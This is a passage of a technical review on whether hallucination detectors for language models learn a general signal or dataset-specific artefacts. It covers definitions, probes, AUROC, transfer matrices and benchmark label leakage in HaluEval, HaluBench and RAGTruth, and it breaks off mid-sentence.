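# Hallucination in language models: a general property of ungrounded generation or a task-specific artefact

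## What the question means and what evidence could answer it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Hallucination usually means producing fluent, plausible text that is false, or that nothing in the model's input or training supports. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

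A closed-book hallucination is a false answer from memory, with no source text supplied. A contextual hallucination contradicts or goes beyond a source text in the prompt. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) gives a simple example of a contextual hallucination, in which a news article gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, but its summary gives 2021.

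A reader who does not already know the answer cannot spot either error from the wording. Detectors that use the model's internal states, or the probabilities it assigned to its own words, often can. Researchers usually build such a detector from a collection of answers already marked right or wrong, then report how well it does on other answers from the same collection. It is much less clear what the detector has learned. It may have learned a general sign of ungrounded generation, where a model makes a claim that neither the supplied source nor anything it learned in training supports. Such a sign would appear both when a model invents a birthday and when it misreports an article. Or the detector may have learned features of one dataset, task or model. Anyone who builds a detector on trivia questions and then relies on it for legal work is assuming that it learned the general sign.

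### One word, several definitions

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) reports that translation researchers were the first in text research to use the word, for translations unrelated to the source sentence. By 2022, Ji and colleagues were defining hallucination more broadly, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and dividing it into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as the Ebola summary does. Extrinsic ones are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if an article about COVID-19 vaccines mentions clinical trials but not China, a summary's claim that China has started trials is extrinsic, though it may well be true. Ji and colleagues also found that usage varied by task. Most of the translation literature used the word only for output completely disconnected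 from the source, while work on question answering often treated world knowledge as the "source".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ended before the 2024 Games might name Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so it counts as a factual error and not a hallucination. The paper also classifies TruthfulQA, a popular test built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, because the errors it catches are human falsehoods that the model learned. *HalluLens* keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. Extrinsic now means inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic includes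 anything the input fails to support, so the sentence about China changes from extrinsic to intrinsic.

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat a hallucination detector's score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark (a dataset with fixed labels and scoring rules). They describe benchmarks along three axes. Provenance is where the errors come from. Some benchmarks collect a model's ordinary mistakes, some provoke mistakes (one withholds the passage that the question depends on), and some contain errors their designers inserted. Typology is which kinds of error the labels distinguish. Granularity is whether the labels apply to whole responses, single claims or stretches of text. These choices affect scores a lot. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or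 sentences. A detector may therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another because "hallucination" means something different in each.

Liu and colleagues think the definitions can be reconciled. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. On their account, both researchers use the same definition with different settings. The settings are a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. This explains why the labels differ,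 but it is little help to a detector that reads internal states. The prompt and reply are identical under both settings, so the internal states are too, and the detector has to give a single score to an answer that the two settings label differently.

Another reason wide definitions make a single signal less likely is that they group errors with different causes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, count every error as a hallucination, including bias and failures of common sense. (They cite an earlier review that found 31 frameworks for the term.) Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, study only "confabulations", which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The three birthdays fit that description. Farquhar and colleagues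 distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and they call it unhelpful to lump these together.

Even on simple factual questions, the term "hallucination" may cover two different processes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions about a birthplace. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may answer that she was born in Portland. It may also wrongly answer Chicago for Barack Obama, because its training text strongly links him with that city, and the same link produces correct answers to other questions. A detector of hallucination in general would have to find something common to missing information and a strong but misleading association.

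Most benchmark labels also record whether an answer is true or matches a source, not whether it is grounded. A model that repeats a misconception from its training data gives a grounded answer that is labelled false. Lucky guesses are true but ungrounded, and they are common in some formats. On four-option questions, for example, a model that guesses blindly gets about a quarter right. A summary that adds a true fact from memory counts as a contextual hallucination, although the fact has a basis in training. Even a perfect detector of ungrounded generation would therefore score imperfectly on many benchmarks, so a middling score is only weak evidence against a general signal.

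The claim that all models hallucinate, on all kinds of task, is often confused with the claim that one internal signal marks hallucination whenever it happens. The first claim has plenty of support. When Bang and colleagues put short questions from Wikipedia to 13 models from 2024, the share of attempted answers that were wrong ranged from 27% for Llama-3.1-405B to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B. All 13 also sometimes described things that do not exist, at rates from 7% to 86%. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that ordinary training should be expected to produce such errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines a model as hallucinating if, after any finite amount of training, it still gives a wrong output for at least one input.

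None of this bears on the second claim. A single wrong output meets the formal definition, whatever the model's internal state, so hallucination could be inevitable without having a common internal signal. Conversely, a model that almost never hallucinated could still show the same internal signal each time it did.

### What a detector reads, and how to score it

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and groups them by how much access to the model they need. Some need only text and check, for example, whether the model answers a repeated question consistently. Others need the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the most demanding need its internal states. Li and colleagues find that more access raises the best achievable performance but does not reliably make a detector better, and that a detector's performance depends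 on the task and the model.

The internal states in question are mostly hidden states. A model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents the token as a list of numbers, often thousands long. That list is the token's hidden state at that layer. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from hidden states, here whether an output is hallucinated. The usual kind is linear:

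$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $g$ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the scores to the labels on known examples as closely as possible.

Orgad and colleagues follow a typical procedure. They let a model answer questions freely, mark each answer right or wrong against a reference, and train a probe on the hidden state at one layer and one token. The choice of token affects how well the probe works. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the whole response scored 0.71 on the AUROC scale explained below. A probe on the last token of the answer itself ("Hartford", in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut) scored 0.85.

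Output confidence is an alternative to a probe that needs no training on labelled answers. One measure is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, a logit being the raw number that the model converts into a probability. This scored 0.75 in the same experiment. Another measure, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, scored 0.74. The probe scored higher than both in this experiment, though much of what it detects may be available from confidence alone.

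A good probe score also doesn't show what the model does with the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cautions that probes find correlations, and that a network may not use a concept that a probe can read from it. One possible reason, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use.

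AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated output above a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a detector scores three hallucinated answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound answers 0.5 and 0.2. Each hallucinated answer can be paired with each sound one, making six pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the 0.4 were 0.5, that pair would be a tie and count as half, giving 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

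AUROC suits comparisons between datasets because the base rate, the share of outputs that are hallucinated, varies widely between them. If nine answers in ten are sound, a detector that labels every answer sound is 90% accurate but useless, a point that *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) makes about accuracy in general. That detector's AUROC is 0.5. A detector that scores well below 0.5 still separates sound answers from hallucinated ones, but ranks them in reverse. To count this in their transfer tests, Orgad and colleagues take the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so their transfer figures cannot fall below 0.5.

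### Four hypotheses

The basic test of generality is to train a detector on one dataset and score it on others. Four hypotheses about what detectors pick up predict different results.

The boldest claim is that the same mechanism operates inside a model whenever it generates without grounding, and that it always leaves the same trace. If so, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) explain in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, a classifier trained on general-knowledge questions should also detect hallucination in law, finance or science.

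Orgad and colleagues favour separate mechanisms, each tied to a task or a kind of knowledge. Their probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between other tasks. They conclude that models encode truthfulness in many "skill-specific" ways.

A third view is that some signals of hallucination are shared across tasks and others are specific to particular tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar view of truth directions, which are directions in the space of a model's hidden states that separate true statements from false ones. It reports some directions that work across every domain tested, some that work in only one, and some in between. The data are true and false statements and various kinds of lying, so the result applies to hallucination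 only by analogy, but hallucination signals could have the same structure.

The deflationary hypothesis is that no signal is specific to hallucination, and that detectors pick up things that correlate with it, such as low confidence or a difficult question. Cheang and colleagues hold a version of this, in which hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, which often but not always coincides with being right.

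### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix lists a detector's scores for every pairing of training set and test set. The numbers below are invented.

| Training set | Tested on trivia questions | Tested on medical questions | Tested on news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Medical questions | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| News summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

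The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the scores at home, where training and test examples come from the same dataset. The other six cells measure transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi summarise such a table by its transfer gap, the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of everything else. For $n$ datasets, with $s_{ab}$ the score of a detector trained on dataset $a$ and tested on dataset $b$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_{a} s_{aa}}{n} - \frac{\sum_{a \neq b} s_{ab}}{n(n-1)}$$

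In the invented table, the diagonal cells average (0.86 + 0.84 + 0.82)/3 = 0.84 and the other six average 3.78/6 = 0.63, a gap of 0.21. Vaddi and Vaddi's matrices, which cover six domains and five models, average 0.783 on the diagonal and 0.563 off it, a gap of 0.220.

If hallucinations share a mechanism across tasks, the gap between home and transfer scores should be near zero in every cell. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a matrix with this pattern, in which most off-diagonal scores are within 0.02 to 0.04 of the diagonal. However, its rows and columns are different models, so it shows transfer between models' outputs but does not test transfer between tasks.

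If hallucinations come from separate mechanisms, transfer scores should be near 0.5, except where two datasets draw on the same mechanism. The invented table roughly fits this pattern: transfer averages 0.77 between the two sets of questions and 0.56 between either set and the summaries. The overall gap of 0.21 does not show this difference, which is a good reason to look at the cells before the average.

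The same table also fits a mixture of shared and specific signals, which predicts uneven and often partial transfer. A probe trained on several datasets at once can distinguish the two explanations. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. They argue that a probe trained on one domain learns a blend of general and local features, so it can transfer badly even when a general direction exists. A harder test would score the pooled probe on a dataset it was not trained on, because it might also succeed by learning several local signals at once.

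If detectors pick up only correlates, the matrix can show almost any pattern. A probe that tracks confidence will transfer to tasks where low confidence goes with error, and will fail elsewhere. A second matrix can account for this by showing how far each score exceeds the score from confidence alone. If confidence alone scores 0.77 on the medical questions above, the trivia probe's 0.78 is an advantage of only 0.01, and the apparent transfer is almost no evidence about hallucination. Orgad and colleagues subtracted the confidence baseline across ten datasets. Most of their raw transfer scores were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the best confidence measure.

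A study can also hold the correlate roughly fixed and test whether hallucinations can still be detected. Cheang and colleagues did this for recall by separating hallucinations that rely on a strong association with the subject of the question from those that do not. For a LLaMA model, existing detection methods distinguished hallucinations that did not rely on such an association from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For hallucinations that did, the range was 0.48 to 0.69. A general sign of hallucination should distinguish these from correct answers much better.

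All four predictions assume that the scores reflect how the model produced its answer. But a detector can rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts a benchmark's labels without being a sign of ungrounded generation. It can then score high on that benchmark and much lower on others, which is the same pattern that separate mechanisms would produce. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes the failures it reports to such shortcuts. Two benchmarks built in the same way can also share a shortcut, which lets a detector transfer between them without detecting ungrounded generation. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares every high score with that of a baseline that uses only the text.

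## Checking that the labels and texts do not give the answer away

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) finds that word count alone separates hallucinated answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.970 in the question-answering part of HaluEval, a widely used hallucination benchmark. Each item has a Wikipedia passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated answer. The right answers came from an existing question set and are mostly short names. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones on instruction, and a filter kept the hardest, as *HaluEval* (2023) explains. These can be much longer than the right answers. For example, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, reprint an item that asks which city two office towers are in, and its hallucinated answer is a full sentence that names both towers and puts them in Albany.

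Hidden states carry information about a text's length and style as well as its meaning, so a probe trained on HaluEval may learn little more than to recognise long answers. Controlling for length isn't always enough. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trains a classifier on six surface features of the answer text. It scores 0.973 on HaluEval's questions and 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with hallucinated answers written by a model. Word count alone scores only 0.710 on MedHallu, so other surface features must also reveal the label. Some datasets barely leak the label, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where the six-feature classifier scores 0.525.

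In HaluEval and MedHallu, the tested model only reads answers that someone else wrote. A probe on its hidden states might still detect that an answer conflicts with the passage or with what the model learned in training, which would be useful for checking documents. But the model has not generated anything, so its hidden states can't contain a sign of ungrounded generation. When a model writes its own answers, the right and wrong ones have the same author, and the probe is applied to the hidden states that produced them. However, someone then has to decide which answers are wrong, whereas supplied answers come with labels.

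### Twenty-two detectors and a text baseline

*PARALLAX* tried to measure how much of hallucination detectors' reported success comes from leaks of this kind. It ran 22 detection methods on six benchmarks with Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, and fewer methods on eleven other models. Four of the benchmarks (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases) supply the answers, and their prompts contained both the right answer and the hallucinated one. The paper classes the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as "live-generated", meaning that the tested model writes its own answer.

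The text baseline uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The baseline is the cosine similarity between two such representations:

$$s(r) = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. *PARALLAX* flags a possible leak wherever a detector fails to beat this baseline by at least 0.05. The table gives the paper's AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for the baseline and two probes. SAPLMA, a method from 2023, uses the last token's hidden state at one layer. DRIFT, which *PARALLAX* introduces, uses the changes in hidden states between four of the upper layers.

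| Benchmark | Text baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 |

DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is unimpressive because a baseline scores 0.98. The leak doesn't help every detector, however. SAPLMA scores close to chance on HaluEval, and both probes score close to chance on the legal questions, although the text gives the label away in both cases. A low score therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is free of leaks, even though a leak can explain a high score.

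*PARALLAX* also replaced HaluEval's supplied answers with ones the model wrote itself, and DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the high score came mostly from the supplied text. However, *PARALLAX* does not explain how it labelled the new answers, and bad labels would also have pulled the score towards 0.5.

The baseline's formula, as printed, gives one number for each pair of answers, so it can't rank the hallucinated answer above the right one. The code must have scored answers individually, presumably by comparing each with the reference, which a detector in real use would not have. Some reported numbers also conflict, with DRIFT scoring 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results and 0.89 in an appendix. The conclusion about HaluEval still holds, because word counts and surface features reveal the same leak without using the reference.

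### Who wrote the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth

*PARALLAX* bases its positive conclusion on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both reach about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.879 across all twelve models. It interprets these scores as evidence of a real internal signal in answers that the models wrote freely.

But none of the twelve models wrote HaluBench's answers. Ravi and colleagues, who built the benchmark, took 10,000 of its roughly 15,000 items from HaluEval, the benchmark on which *PARALLAX* found the worst leak. Another 4,000 come from four sets of questions on finance, medicine and general reading. Half of those have the original correct answer, and in the other half GPT-4o altered the answer slightly so that it contradicts the passage. The last 900 are from RAGTruth.

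Patronus AI, the company behind HaluBench, knew about this. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, written with Patronus AI, maps the answers by meaning and shows that hallucinated and faithful ones form separate clusters. It concludes that a classifier could do very well on HaluBench without seeing the passage or the question, and traces the problem to the HaluEval items. In the later *FlashAttention with Statistics*, a classifier trained on the answer text alone scores 0.842 on the full benchmark. A probe's 0.91 is only about 0.07 higher, roughly half the advantage *PARALLAX* reports, although the two studies used different samples. *PARALLAX* also gives inconsistent figures for its own baseline on HaluBench, 0.77 in its results and about 0.50 in the diagram that explains the design.

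In *PARALLAX*'s transfer matrix, DRIFT trained on HaluEval scores 0.725 on HaluBench but between 0.50 and 0.60 on the other four benchmarks. *PARALLAX* interprets this as good transfer between benchmarks of the same type, yet it classes HaluEval as supplied and HaluBench as live-generated. The HaluBench score is probably higher because most HaluBench items come from HaluEval.

Some of the HaluBench signal does seem to go beyond the wording of the answers. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, detectors that read hidden states beat the answer-only text classifier by more than 0.1 on HaluBench. They may be detecting a mismatch between the answer and the passage. If so, the model can register such mismatches when it reads a text, but it could lack this ability entirely when it writes.

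In *RAGTruth*, by contrast, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models from 2023 some source material and asked them to answer questions, summarise news or describe a business. Human annotators then marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. The errors are therefore natural, which Niu and colleagues consider important because artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from those that models produce on their own. But none of the six models, which were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, is among *PARALLAX*'s twelve.

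*PARALLAX* calls RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read internal states, and states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. Its own table shows two methods outside that range. One, which measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled responses, scores 0.78, and the other, PRISM, scores 0.39.

Other studies report much higher scores on the same dataset. *SIRIN* (2026) tests each of RAGTruth's three tasks separately, using the original responses and human labels. Its best detector, a small language model trained as a judge, scores between 0.918 and 0.935. The best probe for each task scores 0.055 to 0.090 lower, or somewhere between 0.83 and 0.88. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.879 to 0.894 for probes on all three tasks together.

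One likely reason for the gap is the amount of data. RAGTruth has 15,090 training items and 2,700 test items, according to *LUMINA* (2025), whereas *PARALLAX* used 500 in total and kept a fifth of them for testing. On 100 test answers with its mix of labels, a detector that guesses at random will score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of trials. The range *PARALLAX* reports for its methods is therefore what random guessing would produce. Chance variation in the test set could not turn a true 0.88 into 0.47, but training on 400 examples may have produced a much worse probe.

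A mismatch between answers and labels could distort the scores more. *PARALLAX* describes Llama-3.3-70B as responding freely on RAGTruth but reports no new annotation. If the model wrote fresh answers, the human labels belonged to other texts, and every detector would score near 0.5 however good it was. If *PARALLAX* used the stored answers, the model was processing other models' answers, as in *SIRIN*, and the low scores remain hard to explain.

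Pooling the tasks could also inflate a score, because hallucination is far more common in some RAGTruth tasks than in others. However, *SIRIN*'s probes did well within each task. The near-chance result in *PARALLAX* probably comes from its set-up, so it is weak evidence that there is nothing to detect.

The high scores also come from models reading text that others wrote, so they don't settle the question either. *SIRIN* includes one test on self-generated answers, where Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answers questions from the reading dataset SQuAD 2.0. Probes on its hidden states score up to 0.784, which is well above chance but lower than on RAGTruth. The dataset also differs, so the lower score may not be due to who wrote the answers.

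### Labels that depend on length

When models write their own answers, the labels become the main weakness. Many studies have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the answer and the reference answer. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines the two into an F1 score. A common rule labels any answer scoring below 0.3 a hallucination.

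Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and the model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. For a one-word reference and a correct answer of $n$ words, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

A correct six-word answer that contains the one-word reference has a token F1 of 2/7, or about 0.29, so the rule labels it a hallucination. It does the same to longer correct answers. But the wrong date "14 May 1987" scores 0.67 against the reference "14 May 1978" and passes.

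*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two ways of labelling hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets without any source text, and the answers were labelled with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether they were correct. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

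The study then scored six detectors that need no labelled training data. With Mistral, replacing ROUGE-L's labels with the judge's lowered all six average scores, by between 0.05 and 0.17. The largest fall on a single dataset was from 0.852 to 0.584, for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. With Llama, three averages fell and three rose. Rankings based on ROUGE-L are unreliable, even though better labels don't always lower the scores.

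Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers also raised the measured AUROC, in one case from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no new claims. Longer answers overlap less with a short reference, so ROUGE-L labels more of them as hallucinations, and any detector that responds to length then appears to improve.

But answer length still predicted errors under the judge's labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, scored 0.773 and 0.732. EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several answers, scored 0.747 and 0.694, and its values correlated with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89.

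This second effect isn't a labelling mistake. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. But length is a poor general sign of hallucination, because the relation between the two changes from task to task. *Grounding Probes* finds that length alone scores 0.712 on RAGTruth's questions and close to 0.5 on its other two tasks. In HaluBench, after *FlashAttention with Statistics* balanced the lengths of the HaluEval answers, shorter answers were slightly more likely to be hallucinated, so a detector that had learned to flag long answers would do worse than guessing.

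Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic measure may not help much. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared hallucination metrics on four datasets, using 37 language models from five families. Most of the metrics correlated weakly with one another, and only GPT-4 as a judge agreed consistently with the benchmarks' own labels. Its agreement averaged 0.74, where guessing would give 0.50 to 0.56, and was only 0.66 on HaluEval's questions. Two other metrics seemed to work on a pair of dialogue datasets, but only because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were. Poor transfer between probes trained on labels from different metrics may therefore be weak evidence about the models.

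Random and systematic label errors also affect scores in opposite ways. If hallucinated and sound answers are equally common and a share $e$ of each has the wrong label at random, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will have a measured one of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(A - 0.5)$$

Random label errors make detectors look worse than they are. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90, and one whose true score is 0.85 scores 0.78. But errors that correlate with length, as ROUGE-L's do, can make a detector look better if its scores also correlate with length.

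Human labels are more trustworthy, but annotators do not always agree on what counts as a hallucination. Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response, and they agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages. Niu and colleagues also told them to mark details that the source did not mention, even if they might well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, so human labels can count a true claim as a hallucination.

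### One direction in paired examples

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes on data in which length only weakly predicts whether an answer is hallucinated. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogue. The models were given both factual and hallucinated answers, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token. A simple linear probe averaged 0.952, while length alone scored between 0.511 and 0.610.

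To find out what the probe was using, Lee and colleagues separately averaged the hidden states of the hallucinated answers ($\mu_1$) and the factual ones ($\mu_0$), then took the difference, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. This is a single direction in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Ranking answers only by their position along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834, about three-quarters of the full probe's advantage over chance. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

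The 0.834 is informative, but the 0.499 follows from the algebra. Removing the direction gives the two groups the same average in the training data. When all the weights of a linear probe trained by logistic regression are zero, the slope of its training error is proportional to the difference between the group averages. That difference is now zero, so no other weights fit the data better, and the probe performs at chance. Any signal that such a probe could find would disappear in the same way, whether it lay mostly in one direction or was spread over hundreds.

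Lee and colleagues have better evidence that $\delta$ reflects more than writing style. When they moved the hidden states of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, further along $\delta$, the model chose fewer truthful answers on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and when they removed the component along $\delta$, it chose more. The direction therefore affects how the model chooses between supplied answers.

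The direction from the paired examples does not seem to carry over to answers that a model writes. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues had the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answer TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and got 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. The direction scored 0.477 on these answers, slightly worse than guessing. They also computed a new $\delta$ from the generated answers, and it was nearly perpendicular to the old one, with a cosine similarity of −0.095.

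This failure is less surprising given that the examples were paired. Comparing true and false responses to the same prompts removes most differences in topic and difficulty, leaving the differences between the texts themselves. But when a model writes its own answers, it usually gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so the true and false groups also differ in how uncertain the model was about the question. A model reading a false sentence may also represent it as false without having been inclined to write it. The pilot covers only one model and one dataset, but it makes the comparison directly, and Lee and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to paired examples.

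Even within paired examples, the direction differs between datasets. Directions from different datasets have an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for directions from two halves of TruthfulQA that contain different categories of question. Lee and colleagues argue that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, with its own direction. But the two halves also share a format and a way of writing false answers, so a shortcut specific to TruthfulQA would produce the same pattern.

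### Checks to run on a new detector

Researchers can easily add a text-only baseline by training a classifier on the answers alone, with the same training and test items as the detector, and reporting both scores. The classifier's input should exclude the reference answer and the source. If the classifier scores well above 0.5, researchers should judge the detector by how far its score exceeds the classifier's.

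A length baseline takes even less effort, and researchers should report it separately for each task because the effect of length can disappear or reverse between tasks. Where length predicts the label, they can sample equal numbers of hallucinated and sound answers at every length. *FlashAttention with Statistics* did this for HaluEval, which lowered the length baseline's score from 0.970 to 0.500 but left only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers.

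Researchers can use existing benchmarks to study self-generated answers. *CHORD* (2026) uses HaluEval's passages and questions but has the tested model write the answers. It doesn't show the model HaluEval's hallucinated answer, and uses that answer only afterwards to help identify wrong ones. A study could separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of the dataset by running the same probe on supplied and self-generated answers to the same questions, as Lee and colleagues did in their pilot.

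People need to check the labels on a random sample from every part of the data. Ravi and colleagues had experts check 200 HaluBench items and found 94% agreement, but all 200 came from the four parts Ravi's team had built, and none from HaluEval. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reviews existing benchmarks and finds that none provides realistic label errors for testing how well detectors cope with them. Researchers who have both human and automatic labels for the same answers can score their detector against each set and check whether the two sets disagree more often on long answers than on short ones.

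## Checking that the detector is not recognising the task or the question

Models hallucinate more on some tasks and questions than on others. A detector that has only learned to recognise the task or the question can therefore score well on a benchmark, even if the answer texts don't leak the labels.

Suppose a benchmark pools two tasks with 1,000 outputs each, and the model hallucinates in 86% of the outputs for task A and 46% of those for task B. A useless detector gives every output from task A a score of 1 and every output from task B a score of 0. Within either task all the scores are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The pool contains 1,320 hallucinated outputs and 680 sound ones, which make 897,600 pairs:

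| Hallucinated output | Sound output | Number of pairs | Credit for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | Task B | 464,400 | 1 |
| Task B | Task A | 64,400 | 0 |
| Same task as the sound one | Same task as the hallucinated one | 368,800 | 0.5 |

The pooled AUROC is (464,400 + 184,400)/897,600, or about 0.72. For any two tasks of equal size with base rates $p$ and $q$, a score that only names the task with the higher rate $p$ gets

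$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{p-q}{2(p+q)(2-p-q)}$$

A detector that only recognises the task gets a pooled score of 0.5 when the tasks' base rates match, and 0.84 when they are 95% and 31%. Pooling also affects the scores of useful detectors. In the example, 59% of the pairs compare outputs from different tasks, so the pooled score depends more on how a detector ranks the tasks than on how it ranks outputs within them.

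### Task recognition in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in results on RAGTruth. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of businesses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its news summaries. Business descriptions had the highest rate for all seven models the paper lists, including GPT-4, whose rates for the same three tasks were 28%, 4% and 8%.

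They concentrated on ReDeEP, then a leading method. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, start from the idea that contextual hallucinations occur when a model uses the source too little and its memory too much. To measure use of the source, they look at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each head they take the tenth of the source tokens that it weights most heavily, and compare the average of those tokens' hidden states with the hidden state of the token being written. To measure use of memory, they look at feed-forward blocks, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge, and calculate how far each block changes the model's prediction of the next word. An answer of $T$ tokens then gets the score

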